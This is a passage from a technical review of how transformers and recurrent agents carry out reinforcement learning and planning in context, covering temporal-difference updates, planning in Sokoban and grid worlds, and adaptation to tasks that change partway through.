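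The experiment is more informative here. A 30-layer network, again with the same weights in every layer, learned the update from 20,000 random chains. It also learned the update when trained with a Monte Carlo method, which corrects estimates towards the actual returns and never uses the estimated value of the next state, so it hadn't copied its training algorithm. But a network that has to apply the same operation 30 times is already well suited to a method that repeats one step, and a transformer with different weights in each layer has more freedom to do something else.

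### Softmax attention

Practical transformers use softmax, and Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed how it changes the update in *Beyond Linear Attention*. Softmax gives every column some weight, so a state's correction becomes a weighted average of the errors of all transitions, with more weight on those that start in similar states. They call this weighted softmax temporal-difference learning. They demonstrated it on 300 random tasks with a 15-layer network, again with hand-built weights.

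They prove that the error falls with depth if each state's attention is concentrated enough on itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, more than 95% of each state's attention must go to its own transitions. Even then, the guaranteed reduction in error is less than 5% per layer, so 15 layers are guaranteed to remove only about half of the initial error, though the actual error may fall faster. They also prove that the hand-built weights minimize the same kind of training loss as in the linear case, but only in the limit of very long contexts and very deep networks.

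The trained network had three layers with shared weights and learned from 3,000 random versions of Boyan's chain. Its weights came to resemble the construction, with positive signs on the reward and the discounted next value and a negative sign on the current value. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Xie and colleagues built in the step that discounts the next state's value and moves it to the right column, so the network didn't have to learn it. They also display the weights from the point in training that best matched the construction, which shows that training came close to the update but not that it stayed there.

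### Updates that improve a policy

An agent also needs to choose actions, which none of these networks do. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) constructed weights that implement two algorithms for improving a policy. SARSA moves the estimated value of an action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next action the agent takes. Actor-critic methods keep a policy and a separate set of value estimates, and use the errors in the estimates to adjust the policy. One layer of linear attention performs one update of either algorithm.

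Unlike the earlier networks, this one takes as input a short stretch of experience and the current settings of the value function, and it outputs corrected settings. An ordinary program outside the network then derives a policy from these settings, collects 20 more steps and prepares the next input. The transformer's weights stay fixed, and the settings carry what it has learned from one pass to the next. This removes the limit on how far credit can travel, but it means the cycle of acting and improving runs outside the transformer.

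Liang and Lai trained the network to reproduce a teacher's updates, so the algorithm was already in the training data, as it is in algorithm distillation. Their theorem about training goes further than the earlier ones. If the tasks are varied enough and the weights start close enough to a solution, idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps will reach one. They leave training from more distant starting points to future work.

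In the experiments, training worked from small random weights. After 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the important parts of the weights matched the theoretical solution almost perfectly. On 100 new tasks, the network's returns closely followed the teacher's as they improved, and both fell short of the best possible return by about the same amount. The SARSA version also found the shortest safe path around a cliff, a task unlike those it was trained on.

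Two further tests show that the result depends on the set-up. A network with a single softmax attention head fell short of the teacher. The actor-critic version needed the experimenters to calculate how the policy's settings affect each action's probability. When they supplied the raw features instead, the network no longer learned the exact update for the policy.

### Temporal-difference signals in a language model

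These networks are all tiny, and their designers knew which algorithm to look for. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same quantities in Llama 3 70B, an open 80-layer language model from Meta that was not trained specifically on value estimates.

In the main task, the model chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange, and then chose left or right again to receive points. The first choice earned no points directly, so learning it required passing credit back one step. In each of 100 runs, the model played 30 episodes, the first seven with random actions. It often learned the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

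The researchers fitted simple models to the 70B model's choices. Q-learning explained the choices better than a version that considered only immediate reward, but the advantage was only a few percent in the probability assigned to each choice. A model that simply repeated frequent actions did worse than chance.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal activity. At each word, a layer of the model outputs a list of 8,192 numbers in which many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild this list from a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. One feature in layer 34 correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the fitted Q-learning model. Its activation jumped when rewards or transitions changed unexpectedly.

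A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation. It is the highest among a large number of features, so chance could have inflated it somewhat. The causal tests are stronger evidence. When the researchers switched this feature off as the model played, the model's scores fell and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature in the same layer that was least related to the error didn't make the model's choices less like Q-learning. When the researchers forced the original feature to a strongly negative value, later layers tracked values and errors less well.

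They repeated the approach with a 5×5 grid, where Llama had to predict the moves of Q-learning agents instead of acting itself. Its predictions were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it wasn't just continuing a pattern of moves. Switching off four error-like features made its predictions much worse, while switching off unrelated features in the same layers changed little. But these unrelated features were chosen for having almost no relation to the error, so they may have little to do with the task at all. Switching off features that track reward or general surprise would have been a harder test.

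In the last task, which had no rewards, the model predicted the next word in a random walk through 15 words arranged in three tightly connected groups. An agent can learn this structure by counting which word follows which, or by using temporal-difference learning to estimate how often a walk from each word will visit every other word in the near future. The model's features correlated more strongly with the temporal-difference estimates (0.62) than with the counts (0.49). Switching off the feature most like a temporal-difference error reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, when the highest possible accuracy was 25%.

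These experiments make it likely that the model uses something like a temporal-difference error. They don't show how the layers compute that error, and Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no circuit-level account. The signals build up gradually through the model, as they would if its layers performed successive sweeps, but many other computations also develop over several layers.

### Do repeated value updates count as search?

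Reinforcement learning updates don't count as explicit search if that means comparing possible future courses of action at decision time. A sweep uses transitions the agent has already experienced. It checks only whether a state turned out better or worse than its current estimate, without laying out a sequence of future actions. The result is a number for each state or action, with no record of the route that made it high. The agent may then pick the action with the highest number, but doing so compares stored estimates rather than possible futures.

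The timing is less clear, because the sweeps happen inside the forward pass that produces the answer. But in the linear construction, the query doesn't affect the other columns, so every transition's error would be the same whatever state the query contained. The network could therefore do most of the computation before using the query, which is closer to background planning than to search. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the computation this way, first condensing the experience into a context that doesn't depend on the query and then using that context to calculate the requested value.

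Sweeps can still produce behaviour that looks planned in advance. Suppose one trial led from X through B to a dead end, and another led from Y through B to the goal. If the updates use the best available next action, as Q-learning does, they carry the second trial's reward back through B to X. An agent at X will then go through B to the goal, although it has never taken that whole route. If the network also had an accurate model of every transition, repeated sweeps would find the best policy. Textbooks usually count this process as a form of planning.

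A network that learned by Q-learning sweeps would adapt to the wall much more slowly than one that planned. Suppose the context contains ten successful steps east from the second column, followed by three bumps, and the network performs sweeps until its values settle. The sweeps give every record equal weight, and each bump leaves the agent in a cell that still has a high estimated value. The estimated value of going east therefore falls only from 0.81 to about 0.79, and it would take 100 bumps to halve it. Untried actions have a value of 0, so an agent that always chose the highest value would keep pushing against the wall. The planner from the same example removes the blocked step from its map after one bump. To get round the wall in a reasonable time, a network that learned by sweeps would also have to give recent experience more weight or tend to explore.

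## Do these agents plan internally after all?

A network can learn from its context without planning, but some of these networks may plan anyway, since a search procedure can develop in training if it helps and the network has enough capacity to run it. The earliest evidence for this came from the agents' behaviour and is hard to interpret.

### Choices that look planned

Psychologists use the two-step task to separate planning from habit in people. In the standard version, described in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), each trial begins with a choice between two options. Option A leads to place X 70% of the time and place Y 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. There, the participant chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to keep learning.

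Suppose the participant picks A, ends up at Y by the rare route, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A came before the win. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of where the options lead. If X and Y both had an estimated value of 0.5 and the win raises Y's to 0.6, the options are now worth

$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53, \qquad Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

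so it switches to B, although it won after choosing A.

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 48 memory units on a two-step task in ten-trial episodes. The outer-loop training was model-free, but once the weights were frozen, the network's choices followed the model-based pattern. *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) describes this as learning to plan.

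A much simpler rule produces the same pattern. After a win, the agent picks the option that usually leads to the place where it won, and after a loss, it picks the option that usually leads to the other place. If A usually leads to X in every episode, training can store this rule in the weights as four responses, one for each combination of place (X or Y) and outcome (win or loss), so the network never has to work out what either option is worth. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) had already shown in simulations that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones in this task under certain conditions.

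The standard version also gives little incentive to plan. If X gives a reward 60% of the time and Y 40%, picking the better first option raises the chance of a reward only from 46% to 54%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found in simulations that planning brought no more reward than model-free choice. So the network's behaviour is consistent with planning but gives little reason to prefer that explanation to the simple rule.

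### A map that spreads from the goal

Ritter and colleagues designed a task that no such rule can solve. The agent moves around a 4×4 grid of unfamiliar symbols and sees only the symbol where it stands and the symbol it has to reach. After each success it gets a new goal, and it has 100 steps to reach as many as possible. Returning to the place of the last reward is therefore useless. The agent has to remember which moves connect which symbols and combine them into routes it may never have travelled. Earlier agents explored efficiently but did no better than an agent that forgot the whole grid whenever the goal changed.

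The researchers' own design, the Episodic Planning Network, stores every move as a separate memory. To choose an action, it attaches the current goal to each memory and applies the same attention layer to all of them several times. It then adds the agent's present location, and a small network picks the action. The researchers trained the whole system with model-free reinforcement learning, and hoped the repeated layer would learn something like a map of distances to the goal, which would make the best move easy to find.

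After a few goals in a new grid, the agent took nearly the shortest routes. It also learned to navigate real street layouts from photographs, in neighbourhoods with five intersections. In a part of Paris excluded from its training, it reached 28.7 goals per episode, compared with at most 14.5 for earlier agents with a store of memories and 10.0 for an ordinary recurrent network. In the last third of each episode, it scored 88% as high as a reference agent that knew the map and always took the shortest path.

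To find out what the repeated layer computed, Ritter and colleagues froze the weights and trained decoders to estimate the distance from any place to the goal after one to six rounds of attention. Each round made the estimates accurate further from the goal, and this continued beyond the four rounds used in training. The network had apparently learned something close to value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each place from the best of its neighbours. Agents with four rounds did better than agents with two, especially in neighbourhoods larger than those they had trained on.

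This is good evidence that a network with fixed weights can plan over recent experience, but its design helped a lot. The network repeats one operation over the whole set of memories, which is how value iteration works, so it had to learn only that operation during training.

Whether the result counts as planning also depends on the definition. Ritter and colleagues define planning as any choice based on predictions of events the agent hasn't yet experienced, and the network meets that standard. It fits less well with Bush and colleagues' definition, which requires the agent to form sequences of future actions. The network computes its map without knowing where the agent is, so it can't be comparing routes from the agent's location.

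### Shortcuts in a small transformer

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for planning in a more ordinary network, a three-layer transformer with no specially repeated operation. They trained it as a decision-pretrained transformer, which predicts the best action in a query state from a record of earlier moves.

They trained a separate network for each of two kinds of environment. One was a 5×5 grid with a reward in a hidden cell. Each cell had a code of ten random numbers, which the network received instead of coordinates. The codes changed from task to task, but nearby cells had similar codes. The other environment was a tree-shaped maze with seven levels, where the reward was always at the end of a branch. At each junction the agent could go down to the left, down to the right, back up or stay put. The training mazes had some branches missing, and the test maze was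 the complete tree of 127 places.

In the grid, the network earned close to the maximum return when its record contained only one visit to the reward. In the mazes, it needed only a few visits. Fang and Rajan trained two versions of Q-learning on the same records, replaying the data until the values settled, but both did worse. In the mazes, Q-learning with a table did poorly from places that appeared in the record only after the last reward. The recorded moves from such a place might all lead further from the goal, so replaying them could not connect it to the reward. The transformer had learned that moves can be reversed, so it could infer the way back.

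The network also found shortcuts in the grid. When the record showed only a roundabout route from the start to the goal, the network took a shortest route instead, often through cells that the record didn't contain. It did this in over 60% of test simulations, compared with 2% by chance. The test used two fixed layouts, each with 100 sets of cell codes.

The task's design made it easier for the network to take a shortcut through unvisited cells, which makes the shortcut weaker evidence of planning. The grid had the same shape in every task and contained no walls. Neighbouring cells had similar codes, so even an unvisited cell's code gave some information about its location. The network could therefore learn much of the map in its weights and use the record mainly to locate itself and the goal.

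### Looking for values and routes

Fang and Rajan first checked whether the network represented state values, as a model-free learner would, by fitting linear decoders to its internal activity at the query state. In the grid, the decoders recovered that state's value accurately, but they did even better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of the number of steps. For example, a cell four steps east of the goal and a cell two steps east and two north of it are equally far in steps, but their straight-line distances are 4 and 2.8. The network therefore seemed to represent space more than expected reward.

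In the mazes, the decoders worked only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through a seven-level tree. A three-layer network that performed one temporal-difference sweep per layer would have a similar range, because it would carry credit three steps. The network may therefore run such updates near the goal and use something else further away. If so, the range should grow with the number of layers, which could be tested by decoding values from a deeper network.

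Fang and Rajan next tested whether the network retrieved a route when it made a decision. They measured how strongly each memory in the record influenced the chosen action. Memories near the query state and near the goal had a strong influence, while those in the middle of the route had little or none. They then blocked the query's attention to all memories of one place, in one layer at a time. The network could still choose correctly without attending to the places along the route.

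This is strong evidence against a search that steps through the route at decision time. Removing one place at a time can miss information that the network holds in several places at once, but the measurements of influence support the same conclusion. In the mazes, a six-layer network and one trained on unrelated cell codes also relied mainly on memories near the query and the goal.

### A compass in the grid and a marked trail in the maze

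The evidence from the grid suggests that the network builds a map and then computes a direction. Its internal representations of the cells were disordered when the record held only one move, but with 250 moves they formed a pattern resembling the grid. They did so almost as well when the researchers removed all rewards from the record. By the second layer, a decoder could recover the query cell's position to within one cell, and the angle from there to the goal.

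Blocking attention in the first or third layer made little difference, but blocking it in the second layer hurt performance when this hid memories near the query or the goal. Fang and Rajan therefore suggest that the second layer works out the angle between the query and goal positions, and that the network then moves in that direction.

The maze requires a different method, since knowing the goal's direction doesn't help in a tree. The agent should turn left or right at only six of the 127 places, those on the path from the root down to the reward. Everywhere else except at the goal, it should go back up. The network has a strong tendency to do that, so it has to override the tendency only on the path.

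Fang and Rajan propose that the network marks these exceptions in its memories. As it processes the record, it links moves backwards from the goal towards the root and tags the memories on that path. At decision time, it looks for tagged memories of its current location. If it finds one, it takes the turn the memory indicates, and otherwise it goes up.

Several tests support this account. When the researchers restricted the query's attention in the last layer to memories of its own place, the network's output didn't change, so those memories already contained the answer. A decoder could read from a memory's internal representation whether the memory lay on the path and which action would undo the recorded move. Limiting the query to memories on the path was harmless, unlike limiting it to memories off the path. The tags became readable in earlier layers for memories closest to and furthest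 from the goal, and in later layers for those in between, where the network has to combine more moves.

### Is this background planning?

Fang and Rajan conclude that neither method fits the standard categories of model-free or model-based reinforcement learning. In arguing against model-based learning, they assume that any planner must retrieve the places along the route when it makes a decision. That is true of decision-time planning, but a background planner does this earlier and needs only the stored result at decision time.

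The Episodic Planning Network, for example, computes distances throughout the neighbourhood before it takes the agent's location into account, so its final choice could depend on very little information about the middle of the route. An experimenter who blocked only that last step might find no sign of planning, even though the network had already connected the whole neighbourhood to the goal.

The tagged trail in the maze looks like the same kind of computation. The network combines separate moves into a path, starting from the goal, and stores the result where a later decision can use it. The training set-up also encourages the network to separate this work from the decision. Lee and colleagues' original decision-pretrained transformer received the query before the record, but Fang and Rajan put it last and prevented the memories from attending to it. Any work done in the memories therefore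 has to be useful for every possible starting place. This can fairly be called background planning, although the network tags only one path and doesn't compare alternatives.

Each memory can draw only on earlier ones, so a memory from before the first reward can't carry information about where the goal is. This matters less in a tree, because an agent that leaves the goal has to go back along the same path for at least some distance, and the memories it forms on the way back can carry the tags. If the record stopped at the first reward, a network that relied entirely on tags should have trouble finding the goal from the root.

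In the grid, the network did equally well from cells that appeared only before any reward and from cells that appeared only after the last one. Memories of the earlier cells could contain a position but not a direction to the goal, so the network must have worked out the direction after the query arrived, when it had access to the positions of both the cell and the goal. This computation happens at decision time, but it compares two positions rather than possible courses of action. It works because the grid is open, and on the walled grid it would send the agent into the wall.

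So the claim that the network falls outside the usual categories is more convincing for the grid than for the maze. The network was also trained in an unusual way. A random walk with a few animal-like habits produced the records, so the network never had to explore, make a mistake and recover. Its training labels were the optimal actions, so it only had to find a way to reproduce the correct result of planning. An agent that learns from reward alone gets no such labels, and an agent trained by algorithm distillation gets the actions of a learner that is often wrong, so either might develop a different method.

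### A planner inside a Sokoban agent

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from an agent that doesn't learn across trials. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network trained for 250 million steps on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of values for each square, and the network performs three rounds of computation before every move.

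For each square, the researchers tested whether the agent predicted the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Linear probes recovered both predictions far better from the agent's memory than from the visible board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes for the agent and the boxes, often before the agent had moved.

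The network built these routes in stages, extending several at a time forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, much like a parallel bidirectional search. In some examples it first planned an obvious route that a wall or another box blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. Early in training, extra thinking time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the same stage as the decoded plans became reliable.

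Interventions showed that the plans affected behaviour. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's memory to make the short route look unused and the first square of the long route look planned. Altering the last layer this way made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar strength succeeded only 28% and 4% of the time.

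Evaluation has the weakest support of the three conditions in Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, because the evidence for it is mostly examples of the network abandoning bad routes. The network's layout also suits the task unusually well. They found some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

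The agent has nothing to learn by trial and error, because it sees the whole board from the start and the rules are the same in every puzzle. Its memory holds a plan for the current puzzle, not the evidence about what has worked so far that an in-context learner stores. So the result doesn't show that agents such as AdA contain a planner.

### How the Sokoban agent builds its plans

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a similar agent learns to "pace", using up moves before it acts. Its plan changes faster while it paces, which suggests that it paces to get more computing time.

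*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced much of the plan-building process in that agent's weights. The agent's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one value per square. The paper identified 59 of them as path channels, in which a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

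A plan starts as short segments next to boxes and targets. Fixed patterns of weights then extend each segment one square at a time, and they tend to continue straight ahead unless something blocks the way. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these values back along the segment and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to form. When two routes compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression in one example, both routes stayed active.

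They also used what they had learned to help the agent, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, solve a 40×40 puzzle. Multiplying the weights that extend plans by 1.4 helped it keep longer routes stable. The main features of the mechanism appeared in four other agents trained from different random starts.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer because it plans internally and uses something like a learned value function. The evidence for internal planning is very strong, but the value function is more debatable. Training penalized every step, yet the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first and then suppresses competing routes. An observer looking for a stored objective of "fewest steps" therefore wouldn't find one.

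### Adding a planner to an in-context learner

Instead of waiting for a planner to emerge, researchers can add one. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, started from algorithm distillation and related methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms change their behaviour slowly, so a network that imitates them may keep repeating poor actions after the record already contains better information. They therefore trained the transformer to predict consequences as well as actions:

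$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) - \lambda \sum_{t} \log g_\theta(r_t, o_{t+1}, R_t \mid o_t, a_t, h_{t-1})$$

The second term trains the network to predict the reward $r_t$, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the total reward $R_t$ from that step to the end of the episode, given the history and a proposed action. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets this term's weight. At test time, the predictions improve as the history of the new task grows.

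The agent proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, and repeats this from the predicted results. It ranks each imagined path by the rewards predicted along it plus the total reward predicted after it. In the grid worlds it keeps the best ten paths at each stage, a method called beam search. It then takes the first action of the best path and plans again at the next step. This is explicit search, using a model that the transformer has learned in context.

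Planning improved performance in Dark Room, Dark Key-to-Door and a version of Dark Room where the actions change meaning between tasks. The researchers also tested planning on simulated robot arms, with the agent looking only one action ahead and choosing among ten proposals. The table gives success rates on new versions of five tasks. The In-Context Decision Transformer, a relative of algorithm distillation, makes high-level decisions that each guide several actions.

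| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | 86% | 88% | 96% | 67% | 73% |
| The same with planning | 84% | 87% | 97% | 71% | 83% |
| In-Context Decision Transformer | 100% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 76% |
| The same with planning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

On average, planning raised success from 82.0% to 84.4% for algorithm distillation and from 92.2% to 97.4% for the In-Context Decision Transformer. It helped less when the training histories came from a poorly tuned source algorithm, where the average rose from 34.4% to 36.0%. This is probably because the planner chooses among actions that the imitating network proposes, and better predictions of their consequences can't help much if none of the actions is good.

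Son and colleagues trained a network to predict consequences, then had it choose actions directly, without the search. It did about as well as networks that had never learned to make these predictions. So a transformer can have a usable model of its environment and still not plan with it in a way that improves its choices. Adding the search also requires more computation. In the grid worlds, once the agent is tracking ten paths, each further step of lookahead requires predictions for 50 continuations.

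*In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by planning over short sequences of actions instead of single ones. Its system, I-TAP, compresses each sequence into a few discrete codes, and a transformer uses the recent history to predict which codes are likely to come next. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, then explores possible continuations made of these codes. The system translates the best one back into actions, carries out the first action, and searches again.

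The I-TAP experiments used simulated robots and a robotic hand, and included tasks where a hidden condition, such as an outside force, varied between episodes. I-TAP matched or outperformed strong planning and non-planning methods. It infers the current conditions from recent history, then searches for how to act under them. Performance still depended on giving the transformer a suitable length of history, because the search relies on the transformer's predictions.

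## What happens when an obstacle is new or appears midway?

Agents with fixed weights can recover from an unannounced change in their task, at least in small worlds and after training on similar changes. There is much less evidence that they can recover from a kind of change that training never included. Most experiments don't test this, because the task is unfamiliar but doesn't change midway. In AdA's held-out tasks, for example, the rules are new to the agent but stay the same throughout.

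Meeting something new is also different from meeting something familiar that has changed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that earns a reward for touching a certain object. In virtual drift, the robot meets a different object, but the right response to the old one stays the same. In real drift, touching the old object now brings a punishment. The hidden wall in the grid is an example of real drift because the best action changes while the observation stays the same.

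### What a change does to old evidence

A task is non-stationary if it changes while the agent is working on it. Run and Ding sort these changes by what they affect, and the main cases are the reward, the dynamics (what each action leads to) and the observations.

Suppose a robot has learned to deliver parcels to someone's office. If the recipient moves to another floor, the reward has changed. The robot's successful runs are now bad examples, but its information about the corridors is still accurate. If a corridor closes, the dynamics have changed. The robot still has the recipient's correct location, but some of its recorded moves no longer work. If a technician fits a camera that shows colours differently, the building is the same, but the old records no longer match the new images.

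A change usually invalidates only part of the agent's record, so the agent needs to ignore that part to avoid being misled, while keeping the information that is still true. Age doesn't reliably show which entries are outdated, because a blocked corridor may reopen and make older entries correct again.

Run and Ding describe two ways in which old evidence does harm. In stale imitation, the agent copies behaviour that earned high rewards before the change. In context inertia, a long record from before the change outweighs a short record from after it, so the agent sees the new rewards but responds late. They propose measuring the damage by testing the same agent twice:

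$$S_{\text{stale}} = J(\text{current evidence}) - J(\text{current and old evidence})$$

Here $J$ is the reward the agent earns with a given context. If the agent earns 0.9 when its context holds only episodes from after the change, and 0.6 when the experimenter adds episodes from before it, the old episodes reduce its reward by 0.3. Comparing the two contexts distinguishes an agent that learns slowly from one misled by old episodes.

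### What each kind of training data teaches

After a change, an agent has to notice it, stop relying on experience that no longer applies, explore again, and settle on a new way of acting. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) identifies two main difficulties: detecting a change quickly and reliably, and finding a suitable policy while reusing old knowledge where it fits. An agent that reacts faster is more likely to mistake bad luck for a change.

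Suppose a door has a sticky latch, so that it opens on 90% of attempts when unlocked and never when locked. An agent has opened it in each of ten trials, but someone locks it before the eleventh. If the agent's training tasks never changed partway through, a perfect Bayesian with that training would assume that a door that has opened once can't be locked, and would attribute every failure to the latch. If 1% of doors in training became locked between one trial and the next, the same Bayesian would put the probability of a lock at 9% after one failed attempt, 50% after two and 91% after three. If only one door in 10,000 did, it would need five failures to reach 91%.

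How readily an agent stops relying on old experience should depend on how common changes were in its training. Designers of ordinary algorithms often have to specify how much change to expect. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many methods for changing environments need to know the number or extent of the changes in advance.

Run and Ding therefore ask whether a training set contains cases where useful context becomes invalid, and whether training rewards the network for changing its behaviour when that happens. A dataset can cover thousands of tasks and still lack such cases if every stretch of experience comes from one unchanging task. Records of experts teach a network to act well in a familiar task, but also to repeat whatever worked before. Learning histories teach it to explore only at the start of a task and then settle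 on a behaviour. To learn to notice a change and discount old experience, the network needs training records with a change in the middle. It also needs records in which an earlier task returns, or it may learn to ignore everything but the latest episodes.

Standard algorithm distillation has no such records. In Dark Room the goal never moves, so no training history contains a goal cell that stops giving reward, and training doesn't determine how the network should respond to one. It might keep walking to the old cell until the old rewards dropped out of its context. With the 80 steps of context that Ma and colleagues gave their standard network, and 20 steps per episode, that would take about four episodes. With no rewards left in its context, the network would then recover by exploring as it does at the start of a new task, without having detected the change.

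### A map that changes without warning

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, put changes into the training data and then tested for recovery. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent doesn't see the map, and it receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

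The training episodes came from an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on 250 small maps, mostly three to five tiles on a side. Rentschler and Roberts joined the episodes into long sequences in which the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes. They also shuffled the episodes, so the sequences contained no gradual improvement to imitate. The network learned to estimate the values of actions from the whole record, rather than to copy the actions.

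In the test, the map changed unannounced at episode 30. Its holes, size, start and goal could all be different. The agent's return, averaged over 50 runs, dropped at the change and then rose to almost its previous level. One training sequence could hold episodes from several maps, so episodes from the old map were probably still in the context while the agent recovered. If so, the network had learned to give recent experience more weight, as Rentschler and Roberts conclude.

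The test was fairly easy in two respects. Episode 30 is in the middle of the range in which the map changed during training, so the network may have learned roughly when to expect a change. The agent would also see a new starting tile at once, whereas if the only change were one extra hole, it would have to fall in to discover it. Run and Ding call experiments of this kind useful as proof of concept.

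### An agent that keeps repeating a failing path

Rentschler and Roberts' agent explored poorly on its own. To get good results, they started it with only random moves and gradually let the network choose more of them over the first 20 episodes. The early success rate of about 10% therefore mostly reflects random moves, and some of the improvement that follows comes from the network taking over. According to the published schedule, the random moves ended ten episodes before the map changed, which would mean the agent recovered without them. But Rentschler and Roberts don't state explicitly whether the random moves resumed after the change. If so, the schedule could explain part of both the drop and the recovery.

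When the agent failed even with this help, it typically avoided the holes but got caught in a loop, walking the same path until it ran out of steps and leaving part of the map unexplored. The fixed skill that keeps pushing against a wall fails in much the same way, but this agent had its failures in its context.

The model was better at using experience than at collecting it. In another test, it received two recorded paths that crossed, one ending in a hole and the other at the goal. To succeed, it had to follow part of one path and then switch to the other, and it did so in all five trials.

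Rentschler and Roberts partly blame a mismatch between training, where successes and failures were mixed, and the start of a test, where nearly every episode fails. Their training objective probably matters too, because unlike Duan and colleagues' objective, it counted only rewards within the current episode and so didn't encourage exploration for the sake of later ones. An agent trained as theirs was may learn to drop an outdated route without learning to look for another. They suggest counting rewards from future episodes too.

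### When useful experience drops out

A limited context can help an agent forget outdated experience, but it also discards useful experience. In the Dark Room example, four failed episodes would erase an outdated goal, but four unlucky episodes would also erase a correct one. The network in Ma and colleagues' interrupted bandit lost what it had learned in the same way and started over.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that the return of networks trained by algorithm distillation sometimes drops sharply during a test, even when the task stays the same. They tested this on grids crossed by walls with gaps, using 20 unseen layouts of each type. On 9×9 grids with three walls, the distilled network's average return was 0.93 and, by the paper's measure, it was unstable 3.4% of the time. On 11×11 grids with five walls, its average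 return was 0.87 and it was unstable 15.8% of the time.

The remedy is to have the network predict its expected return and write that prediction into its context at every step. On the larger grids, the average return rose to 0.90 and instability fell to 13.2%. These gains are small compared with the variation between layouts. The standard deviation of instability across layouts was about as large as the instability figure itself.

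Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit by analogy with actor-critic methods, where value estimates make learning less noisy, but they call this a working interpretation. There may be a simpler explanation. During training, the number in the context is the source agent's average return at that stage of its learning, so the network has a direct measure of the agent's skill. An ordinary distilled network has to infer that skill from a few recent episodes, and one unlucky episode can distort the estimate. Zhang and colleagues also report robust adaptation under shifts in dynamics and observations. A goal that moved partway through would be a harder test, because a network with a series of high expected returns in its recent context might take longer to abandon its old route.

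### Does the ability fade with further training?

Longer training can also weaken a network's use of its context. The evidence comes from supervised learning, where a network sees several labeled examples and must label one more. It can copy the label of the matching example in its context or rely on example-label pairs stored in its weights.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) found that in-context learning appears and then gradually gives way to reliance on information stored in the weights. This happened even when the context always contained what the network needed, and while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work missed the decline because it stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports a similar loss in language models that had to work out whether a word was a noun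 or an adjective. One form of in-context learning fell to chance after fairly few training steps, while another faded much more slowly.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a network came to rely on outdated associations. Early in training, it matched inputs to labels using the pairings in its context. By the end, it used the context only to narrow down the available labels, and chose among them using pairings learned in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from the first to the second. In tests where the pairings in the context conflicted with those learned in training, the network increasingly gave the old answer.

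Whether this happens in reinforcement learning probably depends on the tasks. In the labelling task, the pairings stay the same throughout training, so the weights can store them. In Dark Room, the goal differs from task to task and the agent can't see it, so the weights can't store the answer and the network has to keep using its context. The danger is greater if someone trains the agent further in a single building whose layout never changes. The weights could then store the layout, using the context would bring no advantage, and the agent might lose the ability to adapt when a corridor closes.

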